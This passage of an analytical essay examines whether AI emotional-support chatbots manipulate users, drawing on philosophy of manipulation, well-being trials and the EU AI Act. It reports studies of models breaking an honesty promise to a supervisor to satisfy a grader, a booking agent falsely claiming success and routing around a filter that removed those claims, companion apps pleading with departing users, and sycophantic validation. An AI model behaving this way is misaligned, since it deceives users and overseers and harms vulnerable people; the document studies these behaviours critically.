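They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that had no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest and could finish its work only by breaking that promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader on style, such as which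 quotation marks to use, also rose during training. Its preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

The 9% figure is more worrying for emotional support. Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the 87% result, and it became honest when it thought honesty would score well. An assistant like this might comfort Maya responsibly as long as it believed its grader cared about her welfare. On the constrained version of Klenk's indifference view, its kind replies would be suspect even if they were all accurate.

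But Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to coding and similar tasks. They note that in ordinary chat a model might rely on habits that please users, and think about graders only in the kind of work it was trained on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. The variety of training tasks may affect whether a model becomes reward-seeking. In a simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse tasks make reward-seeking more likely because thinking about the score is useful in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help settle such questions.

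A model can meet the explanatory condition without seeking reward. In the numerical example, pleas come to dominate even though the model has no beliefs about ratings. Højmark and colleagues' method matters more to philosophers who think manipulation requires an aim, because it tests what a model's behaviour is directed at without relying on the model's written reasoning.

### Testing the explanatory condition directly

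The experiments by Williams and colleagues come closest to fully meeting the explanatory condition. In the booking task, the model falsely claimed success because this misled simulated users into approving, and when the filter removed those claims, the model found another way to avoid the bad rating. Han and colleagues show that changing only the weight on approval changes how a chatbot talks to real people, but they don't show that the chatbot learned to influence them badly. Neither kind of evidence is available for the companion apps that pleaded with researchers in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell study, because nobody outside the companies knows what the training rewarded.

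A direct test would train several copies of the same model on the same conversations, changing only the reward:

- The control copy gets no reward for keeping people in the conversation.
- The engagement copy gets a higher score the longer people stay after each reply.
- The shuffled copy gets the same scores as the engagement copy, but the researchers assign them to replies at random.

The researchers would then say good night to each copy many times, and people who didn't know which copy had written a reply would judge whether it was a plea. If all three pleaded equally often, the pleas probably came from imitation. If the engagement copy pleaded more than the other two, the link between a reply and how long people stayed would explain the difference. Each copy would need several training runs, because runs can differ by chance.

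To avoid the problem with "bye", the researchers would also have to show that pleas cause people to stay. They could test this during training by randomly sending either a plea or a plain goodbye when someone wants to leave. Then they could reverse the incentive by continuing to train the engagement copy with users who leave faster after a plea. If its pleas became rare, that would be strong evidence that they had depended on getting people to stay. The researchers would still have to find out whether people stayed out of interest or because leaving felt unkind.

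The test could start with simulated users, then move to adult volunteers who know that a chatbot may try to keep them talking. A company could run much of it more easily by removing one reward from its usual training and comparing the results. Carroll and colleagues explain that such tests are seldom run on recommendation systems because outsiders need the owner's permission, and owners have little reason to allow research that might embarrass them.

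Even a clear result would only show a pattern across many messages. Suppose the control copy pleads in 1% of its farewells and the engagement copy in 10%. The reward would then account for about nine in ten of the engagement copy's pleas, but nobody could tell whether the plea Maya received was one of them.

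## What makes emotional support legitimate

A company that knew which reward had taught its assistant to plead would still have to decide what kind of support to reward instead. "Support that isn't manipulative" is an unhelpful target while philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Wood objects to defining manipulation as wrongful influence because he thinks moral arguments should identify facts about a situation that give us good reasons to condemn or approve of it. For emotional support, the relevant fact might be that the person would endorse the influence if she understood it, that it fits the relationship, that it leaves her better able to run her own life, or that it serves her interests.

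### What the person would endorse

Endorsement is an attractive standard because it depends on people's own values. Maya would probably endorse Reply A, even though it contains no argument, but she probably wouldn't endorse Reply C.

Tarsney (2024) turns the idea into a definition in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*. A person is in "semi-ideal conditions" for a choice if she has seen all the relevant available information and has had enough time to think. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions, and deceptive if it does the same to her beliefs. Suppose Maya would go to sleep after a plain goodbye, but Reply C keeps her up. The reply is manipulative if she would consider staying up the worse option under semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney leaves intentions out of the definition so that it applies to AI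 systems whether or not they have any.

The test doesn't rule out comfort, because the informed Maya judges what is appropriate for the actual Maya, who is upset and awake at 1 a.m.

The definition of deception also covers excessive praise. Suppose Maya thinks it 70% likely that her ex cared about her, and would settle on 80% after considering all the available information. Reply B deceives her if it lowers her estimate to 20%. A gushing assurance that her ex adored her also deceives her if it raises her estimate to 95%, because 95% is further from 80% than 70% is. Tarsney counts information as "available" if humanity as a whole can find it, for instance on the public internet. Very little about Maya's relationship is public, so for private questions the test would have to rely on what she could find out herself, such as by rereading old messages.

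Tarsney doesn't assume that people in semi-ideal conditions reason well, since deciding who reasons well would require controversial judgments. This causes a problem with delusions. A man who believes that his neighbours are spying on him may have seen all the evidence, thought about it for months and still be convinced. Under the definition, a reply that confirms his belief isn't deceptive, while a reply that gently makes him doubt it could be.

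The definition also covers only what the person ends up choosing. Suppose the assistant makes its replies duller after 1 a.m., without telling Maya, so that she gets bored and goes to bed. She would endorse going to bed, so this isn't manipulative on Tarsney's account. He accepts such results because he thinks we should focus on whether an AI system leads people to choices they would endorse, not on whether it engages their deliberation. But Maya could be glad she slept and still object to how the assistant got her to do it. A better standard would require that she endorse the method as well as the choice.

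### Why AI might need stricter standards than people

People tolerate a good deal of mild deception from each other. For example, a teacher might tell a struggling student she is confident he can master the material when she isn't. Tarsney thinks such deception does limited harm among people because they expect it, can allow for it, and are roughly equally persuasive. AI systems could change this by writing personalised messages to millions of people, by becoming much more persuasive than humans, or by earning the kind of trust that drivers place in a navigation app. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat expert human persuaders, which suggests that the rough equality in persuasiveness is already disappearing.

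Strict rules may also be easier to apply to AI. Tarsney cites a 2021 paper by Owain Evans and colleagues, who argue that AI systems might be able to meet higher standards consistently, that their freedom to lie matters less than a person's, and that checking their statements could take far fewer resources.

A stricter standard would change how an assistant encourages people. A friend who tells Maya "You'll be fine in a month" doesn't know that, and Maya won't hold her to it. An assistant might write the same sentence to a great many people, some of whom won't be fine in a month and may conclude that something is wrong with them. "For most people this gets easier, though it can take a while" is nearly as comforting and much better supported, so little comfort is lost by following the stricter standard here. More would be lost if the standard ruled out every conventional kindness, such as "I'm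 sorry", which misleads hardly anyone.

The standard is hard to apply. Testing a model properly would mean comparing what many people choose on their own, after talking to the model, and after careful study of the question. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model. He therefore proposes training separate AI systems to detect misleading statements and add the missing context.

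### The terms of the relationship

Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong because it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. Those terms vary, so a close friend can beg Maya to stay on the phone a little longer but a bank clerk can't. Greenspan's view explains why Reply C is so out of place coming from an assistant that Maya mostly uses for work, and why Reply A is acceptable from almost anyone.

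A relationship can have bad terms even if people agree to them. A companion app could announce that its characters plead when users leave, and people might sign up anyway. The pleas would then fit the relationship but still make people lose sleep. Some users may really want this, as part of a story they enjoy and can stop at any time. Others may have accepted the terms out of curiosity and find a year later that they can't bring themselves to leave.

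It is also unclear who sets the terms of the relationship between a user and an assistant. Friends work out their terms together over years, and each can object, whereas the company designs the assistant's side and can change it overnight. Users' expectations also change as they go from asking for help with work emails to seeking comfort. Greenspan's standard works best where the terms are already clear and fair, so it is more useful for a work assistant than for a companion app.

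### Manipulation that does no harm

Sarah Buss and Shlomo Cohen would object that strict standards condemn much of ordinary social life. In 2005 Buss called manipulation and deception "pervasive forms of human interaction" that are often benign and even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which may not develop without some manipulation. She denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse such influence. Cohen defines manipulation broadly enough to include soothing someone's insecurities, and he argues that human cooperation depends too heavily on such influence for manipulation to be inherently bad.

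The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests one reply, that these influences aren't wrongful if an autonomous person would consent to them. This amounts to an endorsement standard, and it means we can accept Buss's examples without concluding that manipulation is generally harmless.

Buss and Cohen give a reason not to demand that a chatbot avoid every tactful or soothing phrase. But Maya's conversation lacks some of what makes courtship acceptable. When two people flirt, each knows roughly what the other is doing, and both risk getting hurt. Maya can't influence the company in return, and the company loses very little if she leaves.

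Sophie Gibert (2023) argues, more radically, that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation, and that wrongful cases are wrong because they infringe some other right. Her view can explain why Reply B is wrong if people have a right not to be misled. It is harder to apply to Reply C, because it isn't obvious that anyone has a right not to hear a plea. Gibert would have to name a right that we have independent reason to accept, or conclude that the plea didn't wrong Maya.

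### Being able to run one's own life

Another standard is whether support leaves a person more able to run her own life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, describes the opposite in detail under the name "situational disempowerment." A person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Reply B could disempower Maya in all three ways by giving her a false belief about her ex, leading her to judge the relationship more harshly than she would by her own values, and prompting her to send a message she later regrets.

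On this view, people can lose a skill without being disempowered. Someone who relies on satellite navigation may forget how to navigate by the stars and still be just as able to live as she wants. Deferring to others can be fine too, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. This makes the standard good at distinguishing help from control. An assistant helps Maya decide when it asks what she wants her ex to understand, but it mostly decides for her if it writes the message, tells her when to send it and scripts her answer to the reply.

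Support can increase someone's control over her life and still be manipulative. In an example from the encyclopedia, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and improves her ability to reflect. The student ends up more autonomous, but she could still resent what the teacher did.

Support can also be legitimate without giving people more control over their lives, as when a nurse comforts a dying man. Sharma and colleagues themselves say that in an acute crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment. It is more reasonable to require that support not make people *less* able to run their lives than that it always make them more able.

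### Steering someone for her own good

Support should at least serve the person's interests. This standard rules out Reply C, which benefits only the company, and allows an assistant to disagree with what Maya wants right now. But it also permits paternalism, which means overriding or getting around a person's choices for her own good. For example, an assistant could exaggerate the damage from one bad night's sleep to get Maya to go to bed.

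Tarsney thinks we shouldn't accept paternalistic manipulation from AI for the foreseeable future. His examples are a system that hides evidence of vaccine side effects so that people will correctly believe vaccines are safe, and one that overstates the short-term benefits of exercise. To tell such cases from harmful manipulation, someone has to judge which beliefs are rational and what is good for people, and in practice that would be the developers or their regulators. Tarsney adds that where these judgments are uncontroversial, paternalism is generally unnecessary.

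That last point seems hasty. Hardly anyone would dispute that Maya needs sleep, and she may well agree, but she could still be typing at three in the morning. Even then, tricking her would be wrong because, as Renzo argues, it would impose an end on her.

An assistant can serve Maya's interests without tricking her. It could write, "It's nearly two. Do you want to stop here and come back to this tomorrow?" This steers her, but she can see it and ignore it. She could also decide in advance, by telling the assistant one afternoon to stop chatting after midnight. If she then asks it to continue at 1 a.m., it has to choose between two of her decisions, and there is a good case for giving more weight to the one she made when she was rested.

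### What counsellors do about the same problems

Counsellors also influence people who are upset, and their profession has had a long time to think about the risks. Validation is part of their work, but they are careful about what they validate. In Marsha Linehan's dialectical behaviour therapy, a therapist looks for what makes sense in a client's reaction without approving of everything the client does about it. The therapist might tell Maya that wanting to send an angry message is understandable and still ask what would happen if she sent it.

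Motivational interviewing comes closer to steering. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed this method for people who are undecided about a change, such as drinking less. The counsellor asks open questions and gives more attention to the client's own reasons for changing than to her reasons against it. Counsellors have debated whether this selective attention is manipulative. The method's defenders answer that the reasons come from the client, so it can do little if she has none. When a counsellor should not favour one outcome, as with a decision about whether to have children, the usual advice is to stay neutral. Maya's decision about whether to contact her ex seems to be of that kind, unless there is some danger.

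A client may depend heavily on her therapist at first, but they work towards a time when she no longer needs the sessions. Under professional codes, therapists should end treatment that has stopped helping. Carl Rogers, a founder of modern counselling, emphasised restoring people's ability to recognise their own values and act on them. Sharma and colleagues apply this idea to AI and conclude that an assistant that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering her, even if the aim is to help her.

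They also compare chatbots with doctors. A doctor controls access to medicines and explains the illness, so a patient could easily lose control over her own treatment. Because of this risk, doctors receive long ethical training and have a duty to respect patients' choices. Therapists have similar training, and many also discuss their cases with a supervisor, who may notice that a therapist has begun to enjoy being needed.

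A chatbot has weaker versions of these safeguards or none. Developers train it partly on approval from the people it is supposed to help. Companies can monitor conversations automatically, but usually no experienced colleague knows Maya's case. Conversations have no fifty-minute limit, and the support has no agreed end. But most people cannot reach a therapist at 1 a.m., and friends have none of these safeguards. It would be unreasonable to demand a course of treatment from an assistant that Maya consults once. The comparison with therapy becomes more relevant when someone returns every night for months.

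### Relationships that change what people want

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) is about such long-term relationships. Alignment means getting AI systems to act in line with human goals, and developers often assume that those goals are stable and exist before anyone uses the system. Kirk and colleagues point out that a long relationship with an AI system changes what a person wants and how she judges the system. Socioaffective alignment is the attempt to align a system while accounting for this mutual influence.

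They call the corresponding failure "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape people's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as long conversations or good ratings, but harm people's long-term psychological well-being. They think it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, since people can recognise and guard against an outside attacker. Their paper opens with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot he had not expected or wanted to love. He noted that it never got tired and its replies never slowed down.

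Kirk and colleagues identify three dilemmas, each linked to a basic psychological need:

- Competence: should a system give people what they want now, or challenge them for the sake of their future selves?
- Autonomy: how can people make choices of their own when the relationship keeps shaping their preferences?
- Relatedness: how should the value of AI companionship be weighed against the need for human connection?

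They suggest some measures, though they don't say how to resolve these dilemmas. Designers could add friction that prevents people from losing skills they value. A system could use rational persuasion to help someone change a habit if she asks for that. Tools could alert users to patterns in the relationship that they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

The second dilemma is that a system can shape the endorsement we use to judge it. If a year with an AI companion has taught someone to want constant reassurance, she may sincerely endorse receiving it. Her approval is then weak evidence that the influence was legitimate. We could ask whether she would have approved before the relationship began, but she might have rejected changes that she now has good reason to value. Asking her after some time away from the system may be more informative, because its influence will have had a chance to fade.

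### Trials lasting several weeks

Four randomised trials followed people for at least two weeks. In the MIT and OpenAI study *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people talk to ChatGPT every day. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", a trait that includes showing emotion and an interest in the user. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, the wellness app that never responded manipulatively to a goodbye in De Freitas and colleagues' audit. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people stopped using AI.

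| Trial | Participants and length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, 28 days | Text or two kinds of voice; personal, impersonal or free topics | Slightly less loneliness overall, but also less socialising |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, four weeks | Five versions from cold to very warm; emotional or political topics | Warmer versions increased attachment but didn't improve well-being |
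| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Tracked over a semester | Flourish or a control group | Loneliness fell faster with the app, and resilience rose |
| *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* | 625 people, two weeks | No AI or a control group | Loneliness fell more without AI, and people socialised more |

All of Fang and colleagues' participants used a chatbot, so the overall changes could be due to the holidays or the season. Use averaged about five minutes a day but ranged from one minute to 28. People who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The researchers didn't assign people to heavy use, so loneliness may have led to more chatting rather than the reverse. People who had used companion apps before tended to become more dependent,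 as did those who trusted the chatbot more.

At the same level of use, people who talked to ChatGPT by voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but these advantages disappeared with longer daily use. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of ordinary use, used software to classify more than three million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most sampled users treated ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way, but a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average across all users could therefore look reassuring even if the people most affected were getting worse.

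The trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence about the chatbot's behaviour because they randomly assigned people to different versions. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was four points. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, while people's sense that the chatbot understood them declined. The relationship-seeking versions lifted people's mood a little after each conversation, but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health after four weeks.

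About 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less but want it more, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version, one more showed this pattern than if they had discussed political topics with a colder version. The participants came from a general population, and these signs are not diagnoses. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, because the warmest put people off. Typical models released in 2025 were fairly close to that level of warmth.

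People who discussed emotional topics also had slightly worse emotional health at the end than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). But their emotional health was about the same as that of people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once. The emotional conversations may therefore have been more a missed chance to help than a direct harm, though the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

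The Flourish and deactivation trials had different results, but they could both be correct. An app that people use a few times a week for their well-being can help, even if AI use in general takes time away from other people. Giving up AI reduced loneliness only slightly, and participants gave up all uses of it, so the trial doesn't show that emotional conversations had made them lonelier.

How much an AI companion helps also depends on what people would otherwise be doing. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study it describes, texting an AI companion every day helped less than texting a randomly chosen student or other peer, though the human pairs had briefly met in person first.

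Studies without random assignment suggest who may benefit and who may not:

- Among older adults in Guangzhou, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found less loneliness in those who used AI for company, especially if they had few human contacts. Users who depended on it emotionally were lonelier.
- *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, by way of less contact with people.
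- Among vocational students, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness directly, but also more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness. Support from real people strengthened the benefit and weakened the risk.

These patterns fit the idea that chatbots help most when they supplement human contact or when people have little of it, and do the most harm when they replace it. The patterns can't prove this, because lonely and anxious people may use chatbots differently from the start. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, finds stronger evidence of benefits for structured therapy chatbots than for companions, and treats harms as established for some groups but not for the population as a whole.

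### Disempowerment in real conversations

Trials measure how people feel more than whether a chatbot has distorted their beliefs or made their decisions for them. Sharma and colleagues looked for both problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They had a Claude model rate, on a four-level scale, each relevant conversation's potential to disempower the user. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

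The potential for severe distortion of a user's beliefs was rare, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a crisis. But moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would amount to 76,000 a day.

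The most common way of distorting beliefs was sycophantic validation, and the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Reply B is an example of both. In romantic conflicts, Claude sometimes called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Users had usually asked for such verdicts, often repeatedly. In other conversations, it wrote complete romantic messages for users, and some who sent them regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

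The study found signs of actual harm, beyond the potential for it, in a small share of conversations. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, because users may not notice what has happened or may never return to mention it. The study covers only one company's product, and its data can't show how a relationship develops over months because each conversation was assessed separately.

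In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received higher approval than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval fell below average when users had acted against their values, often because they already regretted it. A thumbs-up therefore differs from the informed endorsement in Tarsney's standard, most of all when the user hasn't discovered the problem.

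### Judging support by its results

Good results don't prove that support was legitimate. Reply B might let Maya sleep, and she might never learn that it had no basis. A trial that measured only sleep would count the reply as a success. The Flourish trial is good evidence that the app helps people, but the app could have produced the same loneliness scores by telling them pleasant things that weren't true. To know whether the support was legitimate, we also have to know what the app told people and whether they could easily ignore it or leave.

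A bad result doesn't prove manipulation either. In Fang and colleagues' trial, one of the personal topics was what people were most grateful for. A question like that could make someone miss a friend without misleading or pressuring her. If Maya describes how she treated her ex and asks whether it was unkind, an honest answer may keep her awake that night. AI can also make people lonelier simply by taking up their evenings, as television can.

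Averages can also hide individual complaints. Well-being hardly changed overall in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but a participant who wanted the chatbot more and more while enjoying it less would still have reason to complain. Another participant with the same scores may have no complaint if she was only sorry that the study was ending.

Researchers could test legitimacy more directly. At the end of a trial, they could tell participants what the chatbot's training had rewarded, show them how its replies had changed as a result, and let them spend a few weeks without the chatbot. They could then ask whether participants would have agreed to be influenced in that way. The answers would reflect Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions much more closely than a loneliness score or a rating at the end of a conversation does.

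## How the law defines manipulation by AI systems

Laws on manipulation by AI systems rely on things an investigator can check, such as the technique the system used, its effect on people's behaviour and the amount of harm it did, because a regulator can't ask every user whether she would have agreed to the way a chatbot influenced her. The European Union's AI Act combines all three, and on the European Commission's reading it applies even if nobody intended the manipulation. US state laws on companion chatbots mostly require disclosure and precautions against suicide, and the few that restrict manipulation mainly protect children.

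### Two prohibitions in the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain AI practices. Two of the bans concern manipulation, and both have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks either one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
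- The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behaviour. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) has the same structure, but it covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" instead of systems that use a technique. It also omits the condition about informed decisions.

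The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, give the fullest account of what these words mean. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are non-binding, so a court could read Article 5 differently.

### Manipulative techniques that nobody intended

The European Commission reads "purposefully" to cover techniques that are designed to undermine someone's autonomy or that "objectively aim" to, although the word seems to require a person with a purpose. The Commission states that the prohibition also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". It says a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, for which it cites the paper by Carroll and colleagues, or because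 manipulating people earns good ratings in training on human feedback.

Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" doesn't count as a manipulative technique, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The trained version of Reply C would therefore involve such a technique, while the chance version probably wouldn't.

The guidelines differ from the explanatory condition in how they treat a plea that the assistant copied from novels. On the narrower reading of the condition, the plea isn't manipulation, because nothing selected it for its effect on users. Under the guidelines, it can be manipulation if the model has picked up pleading as a habit. The guidelines are easier to enforce, because a regulator can find a habit by reading conversations but needs the company's training records to find out what the training rewarded.

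A company could object that a technique can't be purposeful if nobody intended it. The Commission points out that the Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with implicit objectives, which nobody has to program. It also relies on the words "or the effect", but these describe the distortion of behaviour rather than the technique, so they don't settle what "purposefully" means. The Commission itself says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are high. The Commission's reading is reasonable, but a court would have to confirm it.

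The guidelines also cover people who notice an attempt to influence them but can't control or resist its effect. This matters for Reply C because Maya can see that the assistant is pleading with her, which is hard to classify as manipulation under the hidden-influence account. Emotional appeals can be lawful. The Commission describes lawful persuasion as appealing to "reason and emotions" while giving accurate information and leaving people free to decide, which fits Reply A well.

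Reply B might be a deceptive technique, meaning one that presents false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving someone. Here too the Commission makes an exception for accidents. A system that merely hallucinates, or makes things up, may fall outside the prohibition if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards, and doesn't offer the system for sensitive uses such as health. A single invented claim about Maya's ex might qualify. But if training on user approval had taught the assistant to condemn people's former partners regularly, the claim would be hard to describe as incidental.

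### How much distortion and harm the Act requires

Even a clearly manipulative technique is lawful under Article 5 if it has too little effect. The European Commission requires a substantial impact on behaviour, which authorities normally judge by how an average member of the targeted group would respond. They can act before the effect occurs if there is good evidence that it is likely. When manipulation is highly personalised, they may consider its effect on a particular individual instead.

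Reply C might fail this test. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a similar plea kept people in the conversation less than half a minute longer than a plain farewell did, and a regulator would struggle to call that effect substantial. The plea also may not make Maya less informed. The Commission says that an informed decision requires knowing something about how the AI system may affect one's behaviour, and Maya may not realise how well pleading works on her. But the Act's wording fits deception better than it fits open pressure like this plea.

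Significant harm is a still higher hurdle. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission lists several things to consider:

- how severe the harm is
- the context, and whether effects build up over time
- how many people it affects, and how intensely
- how vulnerable those people are
- how long it lasts and whether it is reversible

Two of the Commission's examples concern companion apps. In one, an app imitates human emotions in a way that makes users dependent on it, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicide. The prohibition could cover these psychological harms. In the other, an app uses human-like features and responds to users' emotions to make itself more engaging. It falls outside the prohibition because it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

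One lost hour of sleep is unlikely to count as significant harm. The case is stronger if the assistant pleads with Maya every night for months, because the guidelines mention insomnia among the harms that can follow from psychological distress, and short-term effects can matter if they recur often. It is less clear whether small harms to many people add up. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but says the effects on individuals must always be significant.

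Authorities should also ask whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. The Commission wouldn't hold a provider responsible if a user became depressed because of events in her private life that the provider knew nothing about. Maya's break-up was part of her private life, but she told the assistant about it before the assistant pleaded with her.

Because of the harm requirement, the Act also permits some manipulation that philosophers would consider pro tanto wrong. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. They place it outside the prohibition because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Tarsney, who rejects paternalistic manipulation by AI for the foreseeable future, would presumably disagree.

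### Loneliness is not a listed vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) probably doesn't protect Maya, even though it looks like the natural rule for emotional support. The European Commission says that loneliness isn't a "specific social or economic situation", because anyone can experience it. That phrase is meant to cover circumstances such as extreme poverty, and sometimes temporary ones such as unemployment. A system that exploits loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a), but an authority has to show that it used a manipulative or deceptive technique.

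If Maya were fifteen, her age would be a listed vulnerability. The Commission describes a system that simulates human emotions in ways that foster unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long they stay. It says this may harm their social development and make them more anxious and dependent, and that a risk adults might accept is often unacceptable for children. An authority wouldn't have to show that the plea impaired a child's ability to make an informed decision, but it would still have to show a material distortion of behaviour and likely significant harm.

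Exploiting a vulnerability doesn't require intent either, because it means "objectively making use of" the vulnerability. But the provider's knowledge can still matter. The Commission says that a system with an accidental bias against poor people doesn't automatically exploit them, though a provider does exploit them if it knows about unlawful discrimination and the likely harm and does nothing. By analogy, a company would be in a much weaker position once an employee had reported that its assistant pleads with children.

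### Harm that builds up over many conversations

*Manipulation and the AI Act* is more pessimistic about what Article 5 can do. It accepts that the Act covers significant harms that accumulate over time, but argues that the Act probably won't prevent those that come from long relationships with chatbots. For example, a therapeutic chatbot could reflect someone's despair back to her for months without any single conversation seeming significant. The article gives several examples of chatbots encouraging dangerous behaviour, including one that encouraged a Belgian man to kill himself.

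The European Commission's guidelines address part of this argument. The Commission counts cumulative effects, recognises that psychological harm may not be apparent at first, and says that the prohibition doesn't depend on when the harm appears, as long as it is reasonably likely. In practice, though, it would still be difficult for an authority to connect many ordinary-looking replies to one person's decline, especially since people who seek comfort from a chatbot are often already unhappy. Even in the trials described earlier, with thousands of participants, it was hard to separate the chatbot's effects from those of existing unhappiness.

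The two also differ about what manipulation is. *Manipulation and the AI Act* finds that deception or trickery is central to the definitions it surveys, and suggests attributing an intention to the system. The Commission includes influence that people notice but can't resist, and says no intention is necessary. The Commission's approach fits Reply C better, because the plea can work without fooling Maya, and it avoids attributing an intention to a system that may have none.

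They are closer on disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that such notices are insufficient because people can become attached to a chatbot they know is a machine, and it cites evidence that labels may even increase trust. The Commission agrees that a technique can remain manipulative despite a notice. Its July 2026 transparency guidelines add that long or sensitive conversations may need persistent reminders, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss.

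### Changes to the Act in 2026

According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation of Article 5 can complain to a national authority.

Shortly before that, the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment left the two prohibitions on manipulation unchanged and added others on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The new prohibitions take effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

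The new prohibitions deal with intention more clearly than the older ones do. A provider breaks them if its system is meant to generate such sexual material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A similar rule for manipulation would avoid the argument about "purposefully". A habit of pleading that comes from training is reproducible and has been foreseeable at least since the farewell study, while a plea that appears once by chance is neither. But the EU has applied this test only to sexual material.

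### State laws on companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) was the first comprehensive state law on companion chatbots, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). It requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI system, to have protocols against content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to report to the state each year. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) adds that the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and that people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

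These duties concern what operators disclose and how they handle crises. They apply regardless of anyone's intent, but none of them prohibits a chatbot from pleading with an adult who wants to leave.

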